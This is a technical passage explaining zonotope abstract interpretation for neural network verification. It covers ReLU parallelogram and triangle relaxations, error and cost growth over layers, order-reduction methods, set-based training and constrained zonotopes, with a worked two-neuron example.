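The incoming zonotope is the diamond z₁ = ξ₁ + ξ₂ and z₂ = ξ₁ − ξ₂. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so both are unstable. The formulas give λ = 2/4 = 0.5 and μ = 4/8 = 0.5, and therefore

- h₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₂ + 0.5η₁
- h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ξ₁ − 0.5ξ₂ + 0.5η₂

The zonotope now has four generators, (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). It is an octagon centred on (0.5, 0.5), and its corners include (2, 0), (2, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The next linear step adds the two outputs and 0.5. The terms in ξ₂ cancel, which leaves

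s = 1.5 + ξ₁ + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂.

This lies in [−0.5, 3.5]. The true range of s is [0.5, 2.5], and interval analysis gave [0.5, 4.5]. Compared with interval analysis, the zonotope's upper bound is tighter by 1 and its lower bound is looser by 1, so the two intervals are equally wide.

The zonotope for h is also larger than the box [0, 2]². The area of a two-dimensional zonotope is four times the sum of |det(gᵢ, gⱼ)| over all pairs of generators, which here gives 4 × 1.75 = 7. The box has area 4, and the exact set, a triangle, has area 2. Before the ReLU, by contrast, the zonotope was exact and the box had twice its area.

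The extra area comes partly from negative outputs. At z = l, the lower line has the value λl, which is negative for every unstable neuron, so h₁ and h₂ can be as low as −1 in the zonotope. The parallelogram gives the output range [ul/(u − l), u], while the interval rule gives [0, u], which is exact whenever l and u are. Zonotopes lose precision at the ReLU but are exact in linear layers, where intervals lose precision.

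### Keeping a box as well

Since both results are sound, every true output lies in both sets, and a verifier can use the better bound at each end. For the running network, this gives

[−0.5, 3.5] ∩ [0.5, 4.5] = [0.5, 3.5].

The combined lower bound on s is positive, so the last ReLU leaves s unchanged. With the zonotope's bounds alone, that ReLU would count as unstable and need a further approximation.

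Since a single zonotope usually cannot represent the intersection of the two sets, a tool can store both and use the tighter bounds to classify the neurons and compute λ and μ. This is still sound because the parallelogram only has to contain the graph of the ReLU for inputs that the network can reach. In the running network, the region of h in both sets has area 3.5, half the area of the octagon. PyRAT keeps a box by default because, according to Lemesle and colleagues, the box's bounds take little computation and are exact at the ReLU.

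Using a box to tighten the ReLU step may help little in large networks. Jordan and colleagues prove that whenever part of the zonotope lies outside a valid box, the box allows a ReLU step whose result is strictly smaller than DeepZ's. But when they took the boxes from ordinary interval bound propagation, they saw only very minor improvements. One likely reason is that interval bounds get looser in every linear layer, so after several layers the box may cut off little of the zonotope.

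### Least area is not the best bound

DeepZ's slope is optimal only in that it minimises the area of the parallelogram in the plane of z and h, separately for each neuron. Since the width u − l is fixed, this is the same as minimising the uncertainty about h once z is known. The slope does not minimise the volume of the joint set of all outputs or the width of the final bound. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a ReLU step could minimise the volume, but they consider this to require too much computation, and such a step could not handle each neuron separately.

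The running network shows how far these goals can diverge. The table uses the same slope for both neurons.

| Slope λ | Area of each parallelogram | Area of the zonotope for h | Bounds on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | [0.5, 4.5] |
| 0.25 | 6 | 5.75 | [0, 4] |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| 0.75 | 6 | 15.75 | [−1, 5] |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | [−1.5, 6.5] |

At λ = 0 both lines are horizontal, and the method gives the interval result. As λ rises to 0.5, the area of each parallelogram halves while the area of the joint set grows from 4 to 7. The upper bound on s improves and the lower bound gets worse by the same amount. The best slope is 0 for proving that s is positive and 0.5 for proving that s stays below some limit. Slopes above 0.5 are worse by every measure in the table.

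A verifier can therefore use slopes chosen for the property being proved. *Certifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, a student project supervised by DeepZ co-author Martin Vechev, does this with gradient descent. It keeps the network's weights fixed and treats the slope of each unstable neuron as a parameter. The program computes the differences between the output scores over the final zonotope and adjusts the slopes to make the proof succeed. After each adjustment, it moves any slope outside [0, 1] back into that range. Every slope in the range is sound, so the search can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. However, every adjustment requires another pass through the network, and the best slopes for one image or value of ε may not suit another.

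*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) extends this idea beyond the ReLU. For a given slope, the method computes how far a line must shift to stay on one side of the function. This gives a family of sound bounds that an optimiser can search. For the ReLU, the shift is d from the derivation above.

In a zonotope, the lower and upper lines have to be parallel because the same coefficient λ determines both. Verifiers that do not use zonotopes can use lines with different slopes. α-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on the outputs, adjusts only the slope of the lower line, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) points out. In the running network, a lower line of slope 0 and an upper line of slope 0.5 would give [0.5, 3.5] in one pass. A zonotope verifier needs two passes with different slopes, or a zonotope and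 a box, to get the same result. Constraints on the factors can also remove the need for parallel lines by cutting the parallelogram down to a triangle.

No choice of slopes, even different ones for the two neurons, brings the upper bound on s below 3.5. The property g ≤ 3 is true, but a parallelogram for each neuron cannot prove it, because each parallelogram is built without regard to the other neuron. At the input x = (1, 0), for example, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, so the true outputs are both 1, but at λ = 0.5 each upper line allows 1.5.

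Jordan and colleagues avoid this loss for pairs of neurons by finding the extreme value of a linear function of z and ReLU(z) over a two-dimensional zonotope. They only need to check the corners, the points where the boundary crosses an axis, and the origin if the zonotope contains it. This takes on the order of m log m steps for m generators. For the diamond, the candidates are its four corners and the origin. The largest value of h₁ + h₂ among them is 2, which gives the exact upper bound of 2.5 for s. The same problem is NP-hard for zonotopes of arbitrary dimension because it is equivalent to verifying a two-layer network.

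## How do error and cost grow as layers accumulate?

Each unstable neuron adds a generator, which all later layers have to process. It also adds error, because the generator's factor varies independently of the others. This error widens the input ranges of later neurons and can make them unstable, in which case they also add generators and error.

### The last ReLU of the running network

After the first ReLU layer and the linear step that follows it, the zonotope gives

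s = 1.5 + ξ₁ + 0.5η₁ + 0.5η₂,

which lies in [−0.5, 3.5], while the true range is [0.5, 2.5]. All of the error comes from letting η₁ and η₂ vary freely. The values that reproduce the true outputs are η₁ = |z₁| − 1 and η₂ = |z₂| − 1. Since |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2 on the diamond, η₁ + η₂ is never positive for a real input. The zonotope nevertheless allows both factors to equal 1, and this alone raises the upper bound from 2.5 to 3.5.

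The lower bound is loose because the zonotope does not encode how the two new factors, η₁ and η₂, depend on the input, whereas the looseness of the upper bound comes from their dependence on each other, which is also missing. The zonotope reaches −0.5 when ξ₁, η₁ and η₂ all equal −1. But when ξ₁ = −1, |z₁| + |z₂| is 2 for every ξ₂, so η₁ + η₂ is 0 and s is 0.5.

The last ReLU now has l = −0.5 and u = 3.5, so the parallelogram rule treats it as unstable. The rule gives λ = 3.5/4 = 0.875 and μ = 1.75/8 = 0.21875, and therefore

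g = 1.53125 + 0.875ξ₁ + 0.4375η₁ + 0.4375η₂ + 0.21875η₃.

This lies in [−0.4375, 3.5]. The true s is never below 0.5, so the neuron is active for every input and needs no approximation. The analysis adds the factor η₃ only because of the error from the first ReLU layer. Keeping a box as well would avoid the extra factor.

### How error passes from one layer to the next

Suppose that a layer has slopes λᵢ and error terms μᵢ, and that the incoming zonotope has generator entries Gᵢₖ. If the next layer has weights Wⱼᵢ, the half-width of the interval for its neuron j is

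Σₖ |Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ λᵢ Gᵢₖ| + Σᵢ |Wⱼᵢ| μᵢ.

The first sum covers the old factors, whose contributions from different neurons can cancel inside the absolute value, as those of ξ₂ did in s. The second sum covers the new factors. Each new factor belongs to a single neuron, so the error terms add up without cancelling. For s, both sums equal 1.

One layer later, each new factor affects many neurons, and its contributions can cancel like those of any other factor. Interval analysis allows no such cancellation because it adds up absolute values at every layer. The growth rate of zonotope error therefore depends on the weights as well as on the number of unstable neurons.

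Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, measured this growth with networks that approximate the function sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x for x between −3 and 3. For intervals extending 0.05 to either side of an input, they divided the width of the zonotope's output range by the width of the range found by sampling. The averages over ten trained networks per depth were:

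| Layers | Zonotope width / sampled width |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 1.38 |

Sampling can miss extreme outputs, so the true ratios may be slightly lower. The extra layers hardly improved the predictions, which were already almost perfect with three. A designer who wants to verify the network therefore has a reason to prefer the shallower one.

The size of the input set matters even more than depth in these tests. When Fingerhut and colleagues made the input interval 100 times as wide at eight layers, the zonotope became about 1,200 times as wide, so its width relative to the input radius grew by a factor of twelve.

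A second test used four-layer networks with up to 100 inputs, only two of which have a nonlinear effect on the target function. With 20 inputs, all varying by up to 0.5, the zonotope was 1.77 times as wide as the sampled range. With 100 inputs, it was 360 times as wide when all of them varied and 2.6 times as wide when only the first two did. The networks with 50 and 100 inputs predicted less accurately, so Fingerhut and colleagues do not use them to compare verification methods. Still, the drop from 360 to 2.6 with the same number of inputs indicates that the size of the input set causes most of the error.

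### The cost of more generators

An affine layer multiplies the centre and every generator by its weight matrix. If p generators enter the layer, this takes about p times as much computation as evaluating the layer on a single input. Here p is the number of input generators plus the number of unstable neurons in earlier layers. The ReLU step takes much less computation.

The larger fully connected digit network that Singh and colleagues tested with DeepZ has 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs. One ordinary evaluation takes about 1.65 million multiplications. If every pixel can vary, the cost of propagating the zonotope depends on the number of unstable neurons as follows:

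| Unstable neurons per hidden layer | Generators at the output layer | Total work, in ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 784 | 784 |
| 100 | 1,384 | about 1,010 |
| 500 | 3,784 | about 1,930 |

A program can save most of the work in the first layer, where each input generator has only one nonzero entry. In the worst case, the unstable neurons increase the total by a factor of only about 2.5, because an image input already needs many generators. Unstable neurons matter more when there are few inputs. A network of the size used for ACAS Xu, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, starts with five generators and can end with 305.

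Memory can become a problem before time does. In DeepZ's largest digit network, the third convolutional layer has 28,224 neurons. If a tenth of all neurons up to and including that layer are unstable, the zonotope has 7,462 generators, and its matrix has about 211 million entries, which take up 1.7 gigabytes at eight bytes each. DeepZ needs twice as much because it stores a lower and an upper bound for each coefficient to account for rounding.

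Singh and colleagues report running times consistent with this account. On a convolutional digit network with 34,688 hidden neurons, DeepZ averaged 5 seconds per image at ε = 0.1, 7 at 0.2 and 17 at 0.3. The running time hardly depended on ε for sigmoid and tanh networks, where nearly every neuron adds a factor at any ε.

Zonotope propagation also becomes slower relative to ordinary evaluation as depth increases. In the tests by Fingerhut and colleagues, it took 6.5 times as long as two ordinary evaluations for a two-layer network and about 32 times as long for an eight-layer network.

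### Order reduction with a box

The order of a zonotope is p/n, where p is the number of generators and n is the dimension. To limit computation, a verifier can use order reduction, which replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. The analysis remains sound because the new zonotope contains the old one. For example, PyRAT (Lemesle et al.) merges factors when their number exceeds a limit, which the user can tune for each network.

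Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, describe the standard method, which Girard introduced for control systems. To reduce a zonotope in n dimensions to order ρ, it proceeds as follows:

1. Give each generator g the score ‖g‖₁ − ‖g‖∞, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries minus the largest of them.
2. Keep the (ρ − 1)n generators with the highest scores.
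3. Add up the absolute values of the remaining generators, coordinate by coordinate. This gives a vector δ.
4. Replace the remaining generators by n new ones, where the i-th has the entry δᵢ in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere.

The result has ρn generators. The new generators form the smallest axis-aligned box containing the zonotope of the generators they replace. A generator parallel to an axis has score 0, because boxing it alone changes nothing. The generator (2, 2) has score 2, because a box that contains this diagonal segment also contains a large area around it. Some versions rank the generators by Euclidean length instead of by this score.

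Boxing does not change the interval hull, because the width of coordinate i depends only on the sum of the absolute values in row i, and step 3 preserves that sum. The bounds of individual neurons therefore show no loss right after the reduction. The loss appears at the next linear layer, where neurons that used to share a factor now vary independently.

### Equal scores, different bounds

In the running network, the zonotope for h has centre (0.5, 0.5) and four generators:

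(0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

Suppose the limit is three generators. Girard's method then keeps one and encloses the rest in a box. The last two generators are parallel to the axes and have score 0. The first two both have score 0.5 and are the same length, so ranking by length does not break the tie.

If the method keeps (0.5, −0.5), the other three add up to δ = (1, 1), and the new generators are (0.5, −0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since s = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5, the half-width of s is |0.5 − 0.5| + |1| + |1| = 2. This reduction therefore leaves the bounds on s unchanged at [−0.5, 3.5].

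If the method keeps (0.5, 0.5) instead, δ is again (1, 1), but the half-width of s is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the bounds widen to [−1.5, 4.5]. Boxing all four generators would give the same bounds, so keeping this one does not tighten the bounds on s.

Both reduced zonotopes have an area of 8, up from 7 before the reduction. Neither the score nor the area shows which choice is better, because that depends on the next layer's weights. If that layer computed h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁ + h₂, keeping (0.5, 0.5) would be better. The wider bounds on s also increase the error at the last ReLU, where the vertical gap between the two lines rises from 0.4375 to 1.125.

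### Rotated boxes and absorption

The enclosing box can be tilted or skewed relative to the coordinate axes. The general method rotates or shears the zonotope with an invertible matrix, encloses the result in an axis-aligned box, and transforms the box back. The hard part is choosing the matrix.

Kopetzki and colleagues propose using principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to choose the directions of the box's sides. They compute these directions from the matrix GGᵀ. The inverse of the matrix of these directions is its transpose, so the method is fast and numerically stable even in high dimensions.

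*Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) combines PCA with Girard's method. It keeps the longest generators as usual but computes the directions of the box from the generators that the box replaces. These directions minimise an upper bound on the box's volume.

For h, the combined method gives the same result whichever of the two tied generators it keeps. If it keeps (0.5, 0.5), the box has generators (1, −1) and (0.5, 0.5). The second is parallel to the kept generator, so the two merge into (1, 1). If it keeps (0.5, −0.5), the box has generators (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5), and the second merges with the kept generator into (1, −1). Either way, the generators (1, 1) and (1, −1) remain, and the bounds on s stay at [−0.5, 3.5].

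The rotated box widens the interval hull, so each coordinate of h now runs from −1.5 to 2.5 instead of −1 to 2. An axis-aligned box would have left these bounds unchanged. The rotated box still works well here because the next layer adds the two neurons.

*RAZeR* (2026) distinguishes boxing methods, which add the sides of a box as new generators, from absorption methods, which lengthen existing generators. An absorption method selects n generators, encloses the surplus generators in a box with sides parallel to the selected ones, and adds the length of each side to the matching selected generator. In the running network, the surplus generator (0.5, 0) is half of (0.5, 0.5) plus half of (0.5, −0.5), and the surplus generator (0, 0.5) is half of (0.5, 0.5) minus half of (0.5, −0.5). Absorbing both doubles the two diagonal generators to (1, 1) and (1, −1) again.

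### Comparisons of reduction methods

Kopetzki and colleagues tested several methods for reducing zonotopes to order 1, using 100 random zonotopes for each combination of dimension and order. In fewer than ten dimensions, the box method was fast and gave, on average, one to two times the original volume. An exhaustive search in n dimensions, which tries every set of n generators as the directions of the box, gives tight results but quickly becomes infeasible. With 60 generators in ten dimensions, there are about 75 billion sets.

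One method groups generators that point in similar directions and uses one direction per group. The result is usually tight but occasionally needlessly large, while PCA is more consistent but not the tightest. A hybrid method therefore runs both and keeps the smaller zonotope. Another method starts from the PCA result and searches directly for the smallest-volume parallelotope (a zonotope with n generators in n dimensions) that contains the original zonotope.

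Fewer methods remain practical as the dimension grows. *A practical algorithm for volume estimation based on billiard trajectories* (2019) identifies PCA and the box method as the main ones that scale to 20 or more dimensions. It tested PCA in up to 30 dimensions and found that the relative excess volume increased with the dimension but, at a fixed dimension, did not increase with the order.

Volume is hard to compute in high dimensions. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) instead reduces order by minimising an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance. This distance, when one set contains the other, is the greatest distance from a point of the larger set to the smaller one. The method also allows more freedom in the number of generators, whereas many others can only reach certain orders.

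The shape of the sets may affect error more than the choice of method does. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) found this for volume errors when it compared seven methods, including Girard's, on a pendulum that can hit a wall.

These results do not transfer easily to neural networks. A hidden layer often has hundreds of neurons, far more than the dimensions in these tests, and its zonotopes come from trained weights rather than random sampling. Wide layers also need order reduction less often. With 100 unstable neurons per layer, the digit network described above never has more than 1,384 generators in 500 dimensions, an order below 3, so a limit of order 20 would have no effect.

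Verifiers that carry several zonotopes at once need a similar limit on the number of sets. Kopetzki and Günnemann limit how many pieces a layer may create from a single zonotope. If a zonotope would exceed this limit, they replace all of its pieces with the nonnegative part of its interval hull. They also limit the total number of zonotopes. If there are too many, they keep the largest ones and enclose the others in one box. In the running network, a limit of one piece would turn the diamond into the square [0, 2]², which gives the interval result [0.5, 4.5] for s.

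### Applying the same network many times

Order reduction matters more when a network's output becomes its next input, because the number of generators grows at every step while the dimension stays small. Fingerhut and colleagues studied networks that predict the fill levels of two connected water tanks four seconds ahead for a constant inflow. After every step, Girard's method reduces the output zonotope to order 20 before it becomes the next input set. With two fill levels, this allows 40 generators.

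The experiment used three trained networks with three layers and three with eight, each started from 20 input sets, for 60 runs per depth. Each run had at most 40 steps, and 2,000 simulated trajectories provided the sampled sets for comparison. With three layers, the enclosure grew from 1.3 to 4.3 times the size of the sampled set within 33 steps and was never more than 6.9 times as large.

With eight layers, the median size of the enclosure exceeded one million after 11 steps and reached 2.9 × 10³⁷ after 30. In 26 of the 60 runs, the computation failed because the numbers became too large. Meanwhile, the sampled set shrank by more than four orders of magnitude, so the networks were moving all trajectories closer together. The results varied widely between runs, and in 19 of them the enclosure's size stayed below 10.

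To check whether order reduction had caused the divergence, Fingerhut and colleagues repeated the test with orders of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 on eight-layer networks for the tanks and for a pendulum. Raising the order from 20 to 200 made the enclosure about ten times smaller after 20 steps, though going from 100 to 200 made little difference. But the enclosure became more than 100 times as large as the sampled set at the same median step for every order. This suggests that the main cause of the divergence was the enclosure of the activation functions.

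The ReLU rule makes this kind of growth possible. If l and u both double, λ stays the same and μ doubles. Once a set is so large that the biases hardly matter, each pass through a ReLU network therefore multiplies its size by a roughly constant factor. If this factor is above 1, the enclosure grows exponentially. For a small set, most neurons are stable and the zonotope follows the network's true, contracting behaviour. This would explain why some runs stayed small while others diverged. However, the argument applies to ReLU networks, and Fingerhut and colleagues do not specify which activation functions the networks in these runs used.

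Applying a network repeatedly tests the analysis much more severely than a single pass does. Eleven steps through eight layers amount to 88 layers, and each step starts with all the error of the previous ones. By contrast, the eight-layer networks for the one-dimensional function above had an average ratio of only 1.38 after one pass. The divergence is therefore a concern for networks that control or simulate a system over time, but much less so for image classifiers.

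### Training networks to have small output sets

Training can reduce both error and cost because it determines the weights and biases. In the running example, raising the bias of s from 0.5 to 1 would move the zonotope's bounds to [0, 4]. The last ReLU would then be stable and would add neither a generator nor error.

DiffAI (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) made the computation of the enclosure differentiable, so that training could use it to adjust the weights. When Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on a small convolutional network for colour photographs, they proved 75% of the robustness properties at ε = 0.01 after DiffAI training, more than for the same architecture with ordinary training.

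Adversarial training, which trains a network on harmful inputs found by an attack, had less consistent effects. It did not make the fully connected networks for colour photographs significantly easier to verify. An attack tests individual inputs, so a network can resist the attack even if its zonotope is still too large for a proof.

Kopetzki and Günnemann turned the comparison of class scores over the output zonotope into a loss function. If another class can score higher than the correct one somewhere in the zonotope, the loss adds the largest such margin to the usual classification loss. The penalty applies only to inputs the network already classifies correctly.

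On images of clothing, this training made the networks more robust without reducing their accuracy, which was 92% compared with 91% for normal training. Training normally first and then continuing with the new loss gave 93%. However, the networks had at most five hidden layers of 30 neurons, and the images had been compressed to 30 numbers each, so accuracy may not hold up in large networks.

Set-based training, which Koller, Ladner and Althoff introduced in 2025, directly penalises the size of the output zonotope. Each training step propagates a zonotope through the network and takes about n times as much computation as an ordinary step, where n is the zonotope's number of generators. Training usually takes many thousands of steps, so it adds much more computation than a single verification does.

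*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to train a network and prove its properties at the same time. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. It must be positive on all unsafe states and at most zero on all initial states. Wherever it equals zero, it must decrease along the system's trajectories, so that none can cross to the unsafe side.

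Kranzlmüller and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty on a bound. For the unsafe states, for example, they propagate a zonotope containing all of them through the network and penalise the lower bound of the output until it is positive. The third condition also requires an enclosure of the points where the function is zero. To compute it, they repeatedly split the state space and discard parts that cannot contain such a point. They repeat this in every iteration because the weights have changed. Since all the bounds are sound, a total loss of zero proves that the system is safe without separate verification. The certificate must be differentiable, so an ordinary ReLU network cannot serve as one, but the same principle applies to ReLU networks in other tasks.

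A strong penalty on the size of the output set can reduce accuracy. Fingerhut and colleagues measured this for an architecture of their own, which is the difference of two networks whose outputs never decrease when an input increases. Two ordinary evaluations at opposite corners of the input box give bounds on its output, so training does not need zonotopes. The loss function adds β times the width of these bounds to the prediction error. For the water tanks, the results were:

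| β | Accuracy (R², where 1 is perfect) | Width of bounds / sampled width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9999 | 1.883 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.9985 | 1.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.9852 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.8646 | 1.000 |

A small penalty removed almost all of the error in the bounds with almost no loss of accuracy. Once the bounds matched the sampled range, a larger penalty could only shrink the range itself, so the network responded less to its inputs and its predictions got worse. For the one-dimensional function, accuracy rose slightly from 0.985 to 0.988 at β = 0.05, then fell to 0.939 at β = 1. Zonotope-based penalties carry the same risk, because a network with a nearly constant output also has a small output zonotope. The tanks are especially well suited to this architecture because their next fill levels never decrease when a current level rises.

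## What do constraints add to a zonotope?

The parallelogram relaxation allows negative ReLU outputs because the factor for the approximation error ranges over all of [−1, 1], whatever the input is. A constrained zonotope restricts which factor values may occur together. Two linear inequalities per unstable neuron cut the parallelogram to a triangle with half its area.

### Equations on the factors

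Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, introduced the representation for control engineering, where a program estimates the state of a system from inexact measurements or detects a fault. A constrained zonotope contains all points of the form

c + Gξ, with ξ in [−1, 1]ᵖ and Aξ = b.

The centre c and the generator matrix G mean the same as before. Each row of A and the matching entry of b form a linear equation that the factors must satisfy. Dropping all the equations gives the parent zonotope, an ordinary zonotope that contains the constrained one.

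Scott and colleagues give an example in the plane with centre at the origin and generators (1.5, 1), (−1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −1). The parent zonotope is a hexagon. The single constraint ξ₁ + ξ₂ + ξ₃ = −1 restricts the factor values from a cube to a triangle with corners (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The constrained zonotope is the image of this triangle, which has corners (2.5, 1.5), (−3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −2.5). It is not a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry.

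Koller and colleagues picture a constrained zonotope as the shadow of a cube after some of the cube has been cut away. It is also a slice of a zonotope in a higher dimension. Appending Aξ − b to the point c + Gξ as extra coordinates, for every ξ in the full cube, gives an ordinary zonotope with centre (c, −b), whose generators are the columns of G extended by the columns of A. The constrained zonotope is the slice where all the extra coordinates are zero. Scott and colleagues call the larger set the lifted zonotope and use it to apply zonotope algorithms to constrained zonotopes. Order reduction, for example, stays sound because any zonotope that contains the lifted zonotope has a slice that contains the original slice.

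### Affine maps, sums and intersections

The zonotope rule for an affine layer holds for each ξ separately, so it also holds for those that satisfy Aξ = b. The layer replaces c with Wc + v and G with WG and leaves A and b unchanged, and the result is still exact.

The main advantage of constrained zonotopes over polytopes described by inequalities on x itself is that linear maps are easy to compute. Mapping such a polytope to fewer dimensions means eliminating variables, which can make the number of inequalities grow exponentially. Scott and colleagues consider computations with general polytopes to take a great deal of computation and to be numerically unstable beyond about five dimensions. A layer's linear map from 784 pixels to 500 neurons is far beyond that, but applying it to a constrained zonotope takes one matrix multiplication.

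If a second constrained zonotope has centre d, generator matrix H and factors γ that satisfy A′γ = b′, its Minkowski sum with the first has centre c + d and generator matrix [G H]. The sum keeps both lists of equations, each on its own factors.

As with ordinary zonotopes, the Minkowski sum treats the two sets as independent. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, study systems in which a network reads the current state and chooses a control signal. The next state is a linear function of the current state plus a linear function of the signal. Both terms depend on the current state, so a Minkowski sum would give a loose result. Zhang and Xu instead pad the state's generator matrix with zero columns for the factors added by the network analysis, then add the two terms' generator matrices entry by entry, which preserves the dependence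 through the shared factors and their constraints.

The intersection is where the new representation goes beyond zonotopes. Scott and colleagues define it in a general form, as the set of points x in the first set for which Rx lies in the second, where R is any matrix of suitable size. In state estimation, the first set holds the possible states, R describes what a sensor measures, and the second set holds the readings consistent with the sensor's error. A point belongs to the intersection if some ξ and γ satisfy R(c + Gξ) = d + Hγ. The result therefore has centre c, generator matrix [G 0], both old lists of equations and the new equations

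RGξ − Hγ = d − Rc.

### Cutting with a half-space

A half-space contains all points with aᵀx ≤ β. Over a zonotope, the smallest value of aᵀx is

m = aᵀc − Σⱼ|aᵀgⱼ|,

so a point of the zonotope lies in the half-space exactly when aᵀx is between m and β. Let r = (β − m)/2 be half the width of this interval. Its midpoint is β − r, and every number in it equals β − r + rζ for some ζ in [−1, 1]. Substituting x = c + Gξ gives

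(aᵀG)ξ − rζ = β − r − aᵀc.

The new factor ζ is a slack factor that accounts for the difference between aᵀx and its limit β. Its generator is the zero vector because ζ does not move the point x. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (Raghuraman and Koeln, 2020) proves that one generator and one equation suffice whenever the boundary of the half-space crosses the zonotope.

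In the running network, the part of the diamond with z₁ ≥ 0 is a triangle that has no smallest enclosing zonotope. As a constrained zonotope it is exact. On this part z₁ lies in [0, 2], so z₁ = 1 + ζ, and the equation is

ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ζ = 1.

If the zonotope already has constraints, the same equation is added to them. The bound m then comes from the parent zonotope and may be lower than necessary, which widens the range of the slack factor but does not change the intersection.

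Raghuraman and Koeln warn that the new equation can be redundant, because the parent zonotope may cross the boundary of the half-space even when the constrained zonotope lies entirely on one side. Ruling this out requires either a linear program or a faster test that may miss some cases. The same situation arises in verification when a neuron looks unstable in the parent zonotope but is stable under the constraints.

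### Every bounded convex polytope

Scott and colleagues prove that the constrained zonotopes are exactly the bounded convex polytopes. Every constrained zonotope is such a polytope because the points of a cube that satisfy linear equations form a polytope, and the image of a polytope under an affine map is also a polytope. Conversely, any polytope defined by K inequalities in n dimensions fits inside a box, which is a zonotope with n generators. Cutting the box with the K half-spaces gives the original polytope as a constrained zonotope with n + K generators and K equations.

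The exact set of h in the running network is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The box [0, 2]² contains it and has the form h₁ = 1 + ξ₁, h₂ = 1 + ξ₂. Only the inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is missing. Since h₁ + h₂ is at least 0 on the box, the cut is h₁ + h₂ = 1 + ζ, or

ξ₁ + ξ₂ − ζ = −1.

This equation is the same as the one in the example by Scott and colleagues, except that the sign of ζ is reversed. Both triangles are images of the same triangle of factor values under different generators.

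A constrained zonotope can represent the exact output set of this ReLU layer, which no ordinary zonotope can. However, the construction above relied on already knowing that set. A verifier has only the incoming set and the weights, so it needs a rule that finds valid constraints without first computing the exact output set.

### Equations or inequalities

PyRAT uses inequalities, Aξ + b ≥ 0, instead of equations. Lemesle and colleagues explain that equations would have no useful meaning for their enclosures. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses the same form and describes it as an extension of the original definition. The inequality form extends only the notation, because both forms describe the same sets.

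The cube of factor values is itself a zonotope, so the half-space derivation applies to it and turns each inequality into one equation with one slack factor. Conversely, an equation aᵀξ = β is the pair of inequalities aᵀξ ≤ β and aᵀξ ≥ β. Koller and colleagues, who also use inequalities, note this equivalence.

The two forms differ in size, since a set with p factors and K inequalities becomes one with p + K factors and K equations. Raghuraman and Koeln measure complexity as the number of generators minus the number of equations, all divided by the dimension. Slack factors don't change this measure because each one comes with an equation.

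### From the parallelogram to the triangle

For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], the parallelogram relaxation is

h = λz + μ + μη, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Every ReLU output satisfies h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so a verifier can add both inequalities without losing any reachable point. They make the lower line h ≥ λz redundant. For negative z, λz is below 0, and for positive z, it is below z. Three lines remain:

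- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the parallelogram

The constraints reduce the parallelogram to a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle has a base of length −l, from (l, 0) to (0, 0), and height u, so its area is −lu/2. The parallelogram has area −lu, so the constraints remove half of it for any l and u.

The triangle is the smallest convex enclosure of a single ReLU because all three corners lie on the function's graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains the triangle. This relaxation remains widely used, according to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026). The paper's method ranks neurons by the area of their triangles, represents those with the largest triangles exactly, and relaxes the others.

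The argument that the parallelogram is sound for whole layers still applies when the constraints are added. True outputs satisfy h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so the factor values that reproduce them also satisfy the constraints.

Debbas and colleagues use the same approach for quantised networks, which round each neuron's input to an integer and clamp it to the range from 0 to some maximum C. This function's graph is a staircase with flat ends. They enclose it between two parallel lines, using one new factor, and then add constraints. For example, if the input range extends past both ends of the staircase, the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≤ C on the neuron's output y remove impossible values. The complete version uses up to four constraints per neuron and, under certain conditions, gives the smallest convex enclosure. In their tests, keeping only two constraints widened the output intervals by less than 0.6%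 and made the analysis 35–46% faster.

### Encodings of the triangle

PyRAT keeps the parallelogram's formula for h and its single new generator. Debbas and colleagues write out the two additional inequalities in terms of the factors, where Gᵢ is the row of G for the neuron's input:

- h ≥ 0 becomes λGᵢξ + μη + λcᵢ + μ ≥ 0
- h ≥ z becomes (λ − 1)Gᵢξ + μη + (λ − 1)cᵢ + μ ≥ 0

The upper line needs no inequality of its own because it is the condition η ≤ 1, which the cube already imposes.

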